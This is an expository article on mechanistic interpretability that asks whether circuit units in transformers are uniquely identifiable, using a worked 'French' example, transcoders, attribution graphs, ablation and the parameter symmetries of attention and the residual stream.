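# Identifiability of circuit units when a computation can be divided among the layers of a transformer in many ways

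## Transformers, circuit units and attribution graphs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers divide the network's computation into parts and trace how the parts affect one another. These parts, called circuit units, may be single neurons, learned patterns that span many neurons, or pieces of the network's weights. Circuit units are identifiable if only one division fits the evidence and the stated assumptions. In transformers, the architecture behind almost all large language models, several divisions often fit. Dozens of layers add their results to one running total, and the same computation can be divided among them in different ways without changing that total.

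Suppose three successive MLP layers in a language model build a representation of the fact that a text is in French. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token, a word or piece of a word, separately.) Each layer adds a vector in the same direction, with a third of the final length, and later layers respond to the total. An analyst could diagram this as three units (one per layer), as one unit spread across the three layers, or as a chain in which the first layer detects French and the next two detect the first layer's result and strengthen it. All three diagrams predict the same total on ordinary text.

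Real models contain features that resemble this invented case. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) searched an 18-layer model for features shared by several layers and found many that build up and fade over many layers. They pointed out that a gradual build-up would appear whether several layers computed the feature jointly or one layer computed it and the next amplified it.

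### The residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and passes that vector through its layers. A layer has two halves, attention and the MLP. Neither half replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. Write $x_\ell$ for the vector at one token position on entry to layer $\ell$. Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalization, the update, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set it out, is

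$$x^{\text{mid}}_\ell = x_\ell + \sum_h \text{head}_{\ell,h}, \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x^{\text{mid}}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(x^{\text{mid}}_\ell).$$

The vector at any depth, called the residual stream, is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" by applying a linear map to the stream and "writes" by adding a vector to it. Layer 3's output is still in the stream at layer 20 unless a layer in between adds its negative. Layer 20 can therefore read that output as directly as layer 4 can, and multiplying layer 3's writing weights by layer 20's reading weights gives the strength of the connection between them.

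This alone makes the French case possible. A layer that reads the stream receives only the sum, so it gets the same vector whether three earlier layers each write a third of it or one layer writes all of it.

Each attention head in the first equation moves information from one token position to another, using two separable operations. The first computes the attention pattern, a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens that determines where the information comes from. The second is a linear map that determines what the head reads from those tokens and in which direction it adds the result at the new position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Holding the attention pattern fixed makes a head a linear operation, so attribution graphs are much easier to compute.

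### Neurons, features and superposition

An MLP layer is also a sum, this time over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i w^{\text{out}}_i \, \sigma\!\left(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x + b_i\right).$$

Each neuron has a reading direction $w^{\text{in}}$, a nonlinearity $\sigma$ and a writing direction $w^{\text{out}}$. It measures how far the stream points along the reading direction, applies the nonlinearity to that number, and adds the writing direction, multiplied by the result, to the stream. The ReLU, for instance, is a nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons in gated MLPs, a common variant, multiply two readings together, but they still read from the stream, transform what they read and write the result back.

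The French example can now be written as a concrete circuit. Let $u$ be the unit vector along which the stream carries the raw evidence for French (accents, articles and so on), and let $a$ be the amount of that evidence. Let $v$ be a unit vector, orthogonal to $u$, that later layers treat as "this is French". The stream starts with no component along $v$. Each of the three layers has one ReLU neuron.

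In the parallel wiring, all three neurons read $u$, obtain $a$, and write $\tfrac{a}{3}v$. In the chain wiring, only the first neuron reads $u$. The second reads $\tfrac{a}{3}$ along $v$, multiplies it by 3 to get $a$, and writes $\tfrac{a}{3}v$. The third reads $\tfrac{2a}{3}$ along $v$, multiplies it by $\tfrac{3}{2}$ to get $a$, and also writes $\tfrac{a}{3}v$. The two networks have different weights, but their activations agree at every neuron and every layer for every value of $a$.

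Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. So although neurons would be convenient circuit units because the architecture supplies them, researchers look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents. "Feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) weighs three working definitions and warns against committing to one too soon. It usually treats a feature as a direction in activation space, as does most later work. The stream at a given moment is then approximately a sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength.

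A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than $d$ features in it, which is called superposition. In the 2022 experiments, a small network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, because reading off one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours. Storing the extra features can still be worthwhile, because rarely active features are seldom active together and a ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise.

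The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition of superposition. It requires that the feature directions overlap and that some decoder of a stated kind can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, because rotating directions that don't overlap away from the neuron axes also produces them. The survey's smallest example has two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost completely, while every linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each.

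*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes neurons and attention heads as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. The usual definition of a circuit allows either kind of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) represents the network as a graph of components and their possible effects on one another, and defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Its nodes may be heads, whole MLP blocks, neurons or learned features.

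### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If the features are unknown directions, they have to be estimated, usually with a second network trained on the activations of the first. One such network, the sparse autoencoder, learns to reconstruct the activation vector at one place in the model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature. The autoencoder describes what the vector contains but not how the model computed it.

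A per-layer transcoder (PLT) is built much like a sparse autoencoder but has a different target. It receives the input of one MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output, with only a few features active at a time, so it can stand in for the layer. Each feature reads the input through an encoder vector and writes to the output through a decoder vector, much like a neuron in a far wider and mostly silent MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues studied one such feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Its encoder vector most strongly matched word fragments such as "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", and it seems to respond to Polish and similar surnames. In a blind test, they also tried to interpret 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both trained on another small model, Pythia-410M. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features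 and 38 of the autoencoder features, so the change of target makes features little or no harder to interpret.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads at a single layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP of that layer and of every later one, and helps predict all of their outputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When they replaced all the small model's MLPs with its largest CLT, which had ten million features, the combined system's most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. Outside Anthropic, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released open CLT software in *CLT-Forge* and trained a CLT for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight processors.

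In the French case, PLTs need a feature in each of the three layers, which gives three layer-local units. A CLT can use one cross-layer unit, which reads $u$ before the first of the three layers and writes $\tfrac{1}{3}v$ into each. Lindsey and colleagues give a similar, slightly more complex hypothetical for sparse autoencoders. Two features are present over five layers, and the MLPs of two successive layers combine them into a third. Separate dictionaries for each layer list 13 features in total because they count each feature again in every layer where it appears, while an ideal cross-layer dictionary lists three.

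### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the computation behind one output on one prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model and record which transcoder features are active at each token. They fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from that run. They then add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction as an error term, so that the substitute model reproduces the original exactly on this prompt.

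After these steps, the only nonlinearity left is the activation threshold inside each feature. For two PLT features at the same token in different layers, the influence of the earlier on the later is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation changes from prompt to prompt. With a CLT, the earlier feature's decoder vectors for all the layers in between are summed before taking the dot product. Paths through attention heads add more linear terms. These influences are the edges of the graph, and the nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce up to millions of edges, far too many to inspect, so an algorithm prunes whatever contributes little to the output. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and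 lose about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

One prompt introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and ends after the N of its acronym, which the model completes with "DAG". The pruned graph has three main paths. Each starts at one of the last three words of the name, passes through features that promote that word's first letter in the right position, and ends at the output. Because attention patterns stay fixed, the graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens.

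The choice of transcoder can substantially change the attribution graph. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph collapsed all of them into features at layer 1. This is the French case in a real model, and Ameisen and colleagues see both an advantage and a possible drawback. The shorter graph is easier to follow without the duplicate features. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also strengthened each other in turn, and the cross-layer graph does not show this. If the original model really works that way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

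### Ablation

Since the graph describes a substitute model, researchers need to test its predictions on the original. The standard test is ablation, which means removing a unit's contribution while the model runs and seeing what changes downstream. Researchers often reverse the sign of the contribution instead, which is a stronger intervention. On a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "sport" features and the "Michael Jordan" features separately. Each intervention had a large effect on the answer "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group of features, as one would expect if the two groups act in parallel.

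Across many pairs of features, the influence that the graph assigned to the earlier feature correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating that feature on the later one. This is decent support for the graphs at short range, but they do worse at longer range. When the researchers made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies compounded over later layers.

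Ablating the first neuron's contribution distinguishes the two wirings of the French case. In the parallel wiring, the other two neurons still read $u$, so two thirds of the French signal survives. In the chain wiring, the second neuron gets no input along $v$ and writes nothing, so the third writes nothing either and the signal vanishes. In a mixed wiring where the second and third neurons normally draw half their input from $u$ and half from $v$, three eighths of the signal survives.

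Ablation does not determine how many units there are. In the parallel wiring, the two thirds that survives is equally consistent with a diagram of three separate units, one of which has been removed, and a diagram of one unit spread over three layers, with a third of the unit removed.

### Activations and weights

The French case also shows why explaining a model's activations differs from explaining its weights. Activations are the vectors that the model computes on particular inputs, using fixed weights that also determine what it would compute on inputs nobody has tried. In ordinary data, the evidence along $u$ and the partial result along $v$ rise and fall together, so a PLT for the second layer can read either one and predict that layer's output perfectly. Training on activations therefore doesn't favor the direction that the neuron actually reads, though anyone can identify that direction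 by looking at the neuron's weights.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that the field underrated the difference between describing activations and replacing a computation when it moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A dictionary that describes activations is acceptable if it makes them understandable, but a replacement for a computation can give the right outputs by the wrong steps. His example is a network that computes the absolute value of each coordinate with a pair of ReLU neurons. When he repeated one input in about 5% of a transcoder's training data, the transcoder developed a feature devoted to that input, which has no counterpart in the original network. The feature developed because it let the transcoder handle a frequent input with fewer active features.

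One remedy, which researchers now attempt with a family of methods, is to divide up the weights themselves. But weights are ambiguous too. Olah notes that one can reorder a layer's neurons, or scale a neuron's input weights up and its output weights down to match, without changing what the layer computes.

Suppose an analyst has every weight in a network, every activation on every input, and the result of every possible ablation. In the parallel wiring of the French case, she knows that three neurons read the same direction and write the same direction, but she still has to decide whether to draw three units or one. Is there a fact about which units a network has, even when everything else about it is known?

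## What it means for a circuit unit to be identifiable

An analyst who knows every weight, activation and ablation result, and still cannot decide between three units and one, has run into what statisticians call an identifiability problem. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of the observable data:

$$\theta_1 \neq \theta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\theta_1} \neq P_{\theta_2}.$$

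Here $\theta$ is the parameter and $P_\theta$ is the distribution of the data when the parameter equals $\theta$. The definition assumes unlimited data. If two values give the same distribution, collecting more data won't help tell them apart.

A small example that fails is

$$y = ab\,x + \text{noise}.$$

Measurements of $x$ and $y$ determine only the product $ab$. If the product is 6, then $a=2, b=3$, $a=1, b=6$, and $a=-2, b=-3$ all fit perfectly. Requiring $a=1$ makes the solution unique, and so does requiring $a=b>0$, which gives $\sqrt{6}$ for both. The data support neither requirement, so the analyst must justify whichever one they choose on other grounds or admit that it is a convention.

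### Equivalence classes

All the pairs whose product is 6 form an equivalence class, a set of descriptions that fit the evidence equally well. We can determine the class from the data, but not a particular member of it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls a quantity identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is constant within each class and differs between classes. The product $ab$ meets this condition, but $a$ alone does not because it varies within a class.

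Whether an equivalence class is a nuisance depends on what its members disagree about. Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices. Independent component analysis tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone, by looking for weighted sums of the recordings that are statistically independent of one another. Write $z$ for the voices and $e = Dz$ for the recordings, where $D$ is an unknown invertible matrix. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) restates the classic theorem. If the voices are independent and at most one has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, then every matrix $M$ that makes the components of $Me$ independent satisfies

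$$Me = PSz,$$

where $P$ changes the order of the voices and $S$ changes their scale.

Uniqueness fails without the assumption about Gaussians. A scatter plot of two independent Gaussian signals with equal variance is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes can't be recovered from it. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that non-Gaussian data break this symmetry because they carry information beyond the covariances.

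Not knowing the order and scale of the recovered signals is harmless, because each signal is still one person's voice, but a wrong rotation makes each signal a blend of both voices. Identifiability up to an equivalence class is therefore useful only if the class is narrow enough to allow meaningful conclusions, as *ICE-BeeM* (2020) points out. How narrow it must be depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two categories still works after any invertible linear remixing of the features, while editing one piece of a model's knowledge requires the individual features.

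Differences in order and scale are safe to ignore for circuit units too. The difference between three units and one is harder to ignore, because the two diagrams have different numbers of parts to remove.

### What counts as evidence

In interpretability, the unknown is an explanation, and the data are whatever the analyst chooses to examine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds both choices into a formal definition. Each candidate explanation $e$ receives an expected error

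$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

Here $q$ is a question about the network $\mathfrak{C}$ on some range of inputs, such as what it would output if one neuron were set to zero. The true answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation $e$. $D$ measures the gap between the two answers, and $\mu$ weights the questions by how much they matter. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation minimizes the error, up to symmetries declared harmless in advance.

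Under this definition, a claim that a network's units are identifiable must state the questions and the admissible explanations. If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, and admitting more kinds of explanation can only enlarge it. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

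A two-layer version of the French case shows the set shrinking. The stream carries an amount $a$ of evidence for French along the direction $u$, with $a$ negative when the evidence is against French. Each layer has one ReLU neuron, and in the actual network both neurons read $a$ and each writes $\tfrac12\max(a,0)$ along the direction $v$. The output is the total along $v$. Suppose the analyst starts with no access to the network's internals.

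If every text in the dataset has $a \geq 0$, the output always equals $a$. A network with no threshold, which would also write negative amounts, fits the outputs on this dataset just as well.

**Outputs on all inputs.** Texts with negative $a$ rule out that network, because the true output is zero for them. But the two layers could still split the total in any proportion, such as nine tenths from the first and one tenth from the second.

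**Internal activations.** Recording the stream after each layer shows that each layer adds half. It doesn't show where the second neuron gets its input, which might be $u$, the first neuron's result along $v$, or a mixture. If a share $\beta$ comes from $u$ and the second neuron doubles what it reads along $v$ to make up the rest, its input is

$$\beta a + (1-\beta)\max(a,0).$$

This equals $a$ when $a$ is positive and is zero or less when $a$ is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero for negative $a$. Every $\beta$ from 0 to 1 therefore produces the same stream on every input.

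**Responses to interventions.** The analyst now deletes the first neuron's contribution. For positive $a$, the second neuron receives only $\beta a$ and writes $\tfrac12\beta a$. In the actual network, half of the original output remains, so $\beta = 1$ and the wiring is parallel.

The remaining ambiguity, which Olah noted, is that a neuron's reading and writing weights can be rescaled in ways that offset each other. Inspecting the weights resolves it. In principle, this also makes the earlier evidence redundant, because anyone with the weights can calculate every output, every activation and the result of every intervention. In practice, large models are too complicated to understand by inspecting their weights, so researchers still run the interventions.

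Interpretability methods differ in how much of this evidence they use. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide them into observation-based methods, which inspect weights, activations or gradients, and intervention-based methods, which alter something and measure the effect. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, where evidence from a lower rung cannot support a claim on a higher one. For example, if an activation predicts whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be decoded from that activation, but only an intervention can show that changing the activation changes refusals. Even then, the activation may not be the only refusal mechanism, because others may have the same effect.

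The evidence in the two-layer example doesn't help us decide whether to draw one unit or two. Each step let us distinguish one network from another, but drawing one unit or two only changes how we describe the same network.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of whether explanations are unique often run together three questions.

The rescaled neuron is an example of a parameter symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the network's function the same. This ambiguity matters most for methods that use the weights as evidence, because two networks that compute the same function should not get different explanations just because their neurons are scaled differently.

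*How many sets of units describe one weight setting?* This is the question about the French diagrams, and it also arises for learned features. An autoencoder has an encoder $r$, which turns an activation vector into feature values, and a decoder $g$, which turns them back. For any invertible remixing $m$ of the feature values, the encoder $m^{-1}\circ r$ and the decoder $g \circ m$ give the same reconstructions as $r$ and $g$, because $m$ and $m^{-1}$ cancel, but the features are different. If active features are penalized, most remixings score worse. Joshi and colleagues caution that several sparse dictionaries can still score about equally well, so a good score does not guarantee that the features are unique.

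*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an example with a single binary input $X$. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The candidate explanations are the four subsets of $\{A, B\}$, and each is tested by setting the nodes outside it to zero. $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, and any further preference between them would be arbitrary, because swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged. Interventions on the full network can distinguish the candidates. Forcing $A$ to 1 makes the output 1 even when $X$ is 0, which the circuit $\{B\}$ fails to predict. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, so only $\{A,B\}$ passes every test.

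Simplicity favors the two smallest circuits here, but interventions rule out both. Interventions don't settle whether $A$ and $B$ are separate units, because the four candidates include $\{A,B\}$ only as a pair of nodes, not as one unit stored twice. The answer is unique partly because only these four candidates were considered. *Dead Salmons* asks researchers to report such restrictions so that readers can recognize them as assumptions and not findings.

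Published work rarely states the assumptions needed for identification. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers that make causal claims and found that none had a section on these assumptions. The papers instead reported scores for faithfulness or the effect of ablation. A further audit of 30 papers with two human coders found a similar pattern, although some of the counts depended on the coding rules. "Validation is not identification," they write. A high score shows that an explanation passes a test, but a rival explanation may pass it too.

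### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many rival explanations of a trained network meet the same standard of success, using networks small enough to search the possibilities exhaustively. An explanation consists of an algorithm (the "what") and the part of the network that carries it out (the "where"). People often give different explanations because they want to know different things, so the paper fixes the behavior and the standard of success in advance. It counts two explanations as incompatible if they disagree about either the algorithm or its location.

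Each network was a plain MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of $k$ neurons and one output for each task. The tasks were logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Explaining the network means saying which simpler gates it combines to compute a gate like XOR and which neurons compute them.

Researchers usually do this in one of two ways. The first, "where-then-what", begins by finding a circuit. Méloux and colleagues ran each possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that gave the right output on all the test data. They then looked for gates that the neurons in each remaining subnetwork could be computing. A neuron's activations had to fall into a high group and a low group that matched the gate's outputs, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding it.

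The second, "what-then-where", begins with a candidate algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both". The researchers searched for neurons that hold the results of its intermediate steps. To test whether a neuron holds "at least one input is 1", they ran the network on one input, saved the neuron's activation, and inserted it while the network processed another input. The network's output should match what the algorithm gives after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of input pairs for which the two outputs match, and they accepted only a perfect score.

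Both strategies produced many winners. Méloux and colleagues give detailed counts for two XOR networks, each with three neurons per hidden layer.

| What passed the tests | First XOR network | Second XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR alone | 85 | 59 |
| Gate interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms with a perfect interchange score | 2 of 2 tried | 4 of 56 tried |
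| Placements of those algorithms in the network | 159 | 12 |

So neither strategy gives a unique "what" or a unique "where". Choosing the sparsest or simplest candidate did not single one out either.

The totals overstate the disagreement. Two of the four successful algorithms in the second network are "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". A standard rule of logic turns one formula into the other, and the search placed their steps on the same neurons with "true" and "false" swapped. Anyone who considers this relabeling harmless would count them as one algorithm.

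Many of the gate interpretations also differ only in situations that never arise. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in the second network, four of which assign the same gates to the hidden neurons and differ only in the output gate. With those hidden gates, the two neurons that feed the output always have opposite values, and all four output gates give the same result for opposite values. Forcing the two neurons to be both on, and then both off, would eliminate all but one of the four. The where-then-what tests include no such intervention, which helps explain why so many interpretations pass them.

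Other differences are real. In the second network, two neurons in the first hidden layer each get a perfect score as the location of the step "at least one input is 1", even though the test uses interventions, and no relabeling turns one neuron into the other.

Even interventions are weak evidence if the analyst has too much freedom in translating activations into the steps of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complex translation always achieves a perfect match. In its experiments, nonlinear translations reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on randomly initialized models. Méloux and colleagues used far simpler translations and still found several perfect matches. They also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, so passing the tests does not show that training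 built the mechanism.

The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network, excluding networks for which the search found nothing, rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The true circuit counts are probably higher, because the search in this experiment covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network's components.

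Poor training may account for some of the problem, since training some networks to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of successful algorithms. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from about 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The number of explanations fell more consistently when one network had to learn several gates at once, though adding gates beyond about four made no clear difference.

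The result for several gates is one reason to be careful about applying these counts to language models. A network with nine or ten components and a single gate to learn has spare capacity for duplicates. A language model has to fit a huge number of tasks into its weights, so it may have less room for duplicates. But the number of explanations rose steeply with width, and language models are much wider. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why it would.

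Their larger-scale test doesn't settle this. They trained a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by a few much smaller layers, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Each of these, joined to the intact earlier layers, is a circuit for the whole network. But the part they searched has only three neurons per layer, so it is about as small as the XOR networks.

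These networks also lack a residual stream, so their layers cannot build up a shared total as they do in the French case. Transformers therefore have a source of ambiguity that these experiments did not test.

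## Weight changes that leave a transformer's function unchanged

Two transformers can compute exactly the same function even though every number in their attention matrices differs. The weight changes that turn one into the other are called parameter symmetries. The best-known symmetries keep every computation in the same layer, but they still matter for circuit units because an analyst who searches the raw weights may find a pattern in one transformer that is absent from the other.

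In most of these symmetries, one matrix changes and the next matrix changes to cancel the effect. Which changes can cancel depends on what lies between the two matrices.

### Neurons in an MLP layer

Stack the reading directions of a layer's neurons as the rows of a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, and their writing directions as the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$. Without biases, the layer computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$. Now replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $gW_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}g^{-1}$, where $g$ is an invertible matrix. The output stays the same if

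$$\sigma(gz) = g\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), uses a slightly more general form of this condition to identify the symmetries of many kinds of layer.

Any $g$ that only reorders the neurons satisfies this condition, because $\sigma$ is the same function for every neuron. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so they can be ordered in 3,072! (3,072 factorial) equivalent ways.

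ReLU neurons can also be rescaled, since $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. In the French case, a neuron that reads $10u$ and writes along $\tfrac{1}{30}v$ computes the same thing as one that reads $u$ and writes along $\tfrac13 v$. Any bias must also grow tenfold. Tanh allows only a change of sign, and GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2, allows no rescaling. In the gated MLPs of Llama-style models, only one of a neuron's two readings, the "gate", passes through a nonlinearity. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the other reading can grow by a factor $c$ while the writing weights shrink by the same factor.

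*Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) explains that rotating the neurons' outputs into one another changes the transformer's function with any of these nonlinearities, because each nonlinearity acts on one number at a time. For example, ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$, and a 45-degree rotation then gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating first gives about $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The nonlinearity therefore fixes the neurons as the axes of the MLP's hidden space, although they can still be reordered and sometimes rescaled.

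### Queries, keys, values and outputs

The hidden space of an attention head has no such axes. A head multiplies the stream vector $x$ at the current token by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector $y$ at an earlier token by $W_K$ to get a key. In GPT-2 small, each has 64 numbers. The dot product of query and key, up to a constant factor, is the score

$$(W_Q x)^\top (W_K y) = x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y,$$

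and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Nothing nonlinear stands between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$ gives a symmetry:

$$W_Q \to M^{-\top} W_Q, \qquad W_K \to M W_K.$$

The new product is $W_Q^\top M^{-1} M W_K$, which equals the old one.

In a head with two dimensions instead of 64, a query $(2,1)$ and a key $(3,4)$ have a score of $6+4=10$. If $M$ adds the key's second coordinate to its first, the key becomes $(7,4)$. The matching change to the query subtracts its first coordinate from its second, giving $(2,-1)$. The score is still $14-4=10$. An analyst who had assigned a meaning to the second query coordinate would now see its sign reversed on this input, though the head behaves identically.

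The same freedom exists in the value and output matrices. The head multiplies $y$ by $W_V$ to get a value, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by $W_O$ to write to the stream. Averaging is linear, so replacing $W_V$ with $N W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O N^{-1}$ leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible $N$. The order of the heads is also arbitrary because the layer adds their outputs.

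Weight decay, a standard part of training, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Bento and Seabra note that orthogonal changes of basis (rotations and reflections) preserve this sum, but other invertible changes may not. Weight decay can therefore favour some settings of a head's weights over others that compute the same function, but it penalizes equally any settings that differ only by an orthogonal change of basis.

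### Rotary positions and shared keys

Many recent language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which removes most of the freedom between queries and keys. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair, or plane, turns at its own speed. The score for two tokens whose positions differ by $\Delta$ becomes

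$$x^\top W_Q^\top\, \Theta_\Delta\, W_K\, y,$$

where $\Theta_\Delta$ contains the rotations for that offset. After a change of basis, the middle of this expression is $M^{-1}\Theta_\Delta M$, so $M$ must commute with $\Theta_\Delta$ for every offset.

The change in the two-dimensional example fails this test. At an offset where RoPE makes a quarter turn, the key $(3,4)$ becomes $(-4,3)$, and its score with the query $(2,1)$ is $-5$. The altered key $(7,4)$ becomes $(-4,7)$, and its score with the altered query $(2,-1)$ is $-15$.

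A matrix that commutes with all of RoPE's rotations cannot mix planes that turn at different speeds. Within one plane, it can only rotate and rescale, which amounts to multiplying by a nonzero complex number. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the remaining query-key group as one such number per plane. A head of size 64 has 32 planes with two free real numbers in each, so 64 of the original $64^2 = 4{,}096$ dimensions remain. Values and outputs keep all 4,096, because RoPE does not act on them. Older encodings that add a position vector to the input leave the whole query-key group intact.

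Grouped-query attention, another common design, makes several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Changing the basis of the shared keys then requires the same compensating change in every query matrix of the group, and changing the basis of the shared values requires the same in every output matrix. Each group therefore has one $M$ and one $N$, rather than one of each per head (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*). Grouping also limits how heads can be reordered. Heads can trade places within a group, and whole groups can trade places, but a head cannot move to another group by itself.

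For a layer that uses both designs, *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the number of free query-key dimensions as $GD$ for $G$ groups of head size $D$, compared with $HD^2$ for $H$ ordinary heads. With 32 heads of size 128 in eight groups, that is 1,024 instead of 524,288. The number of free value-output dimensions falls only fourfold, from 524,288 to 131,072.

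### Rotating the residual stream

The changes so far can be made in one layer without touching any other. One further symmetry involves every layer at once. It depends on the normalization that each layer applies to what it reads. In many recent models this is RMSNorm, which without its learned scales is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. An orthogonal matrix $R$ does not change lengths, so $\text{RMSNorm}(Rx) = R\,\text{RMSNorm}(x)$. *SliceGPT* (2024) turned this into a theorem about whole transformers, and Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, list the change that each matrix needs:

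- The token embeddings, and any position embeddings, turn by $R$.
- Matrices that write to the stream ($W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$) become $RW$.
- Matrices that read from it ($W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and the final matrix that scores the possible next tokens) become $WR^\top$.

If the stream entering a layer is $Rx$ instead of $x$, the layer's reading matrices compute $WR^\top R\,\text{RMSNorm}(x)$, so $R$ cancels and every query, key, value and neuron has its old activation. The layer then writes its old output multiplied by $R$. Adding this to the stream gives the old sum multiplied by $R$, so the same argument applies to the next layer. The final matrix cancels $R$, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

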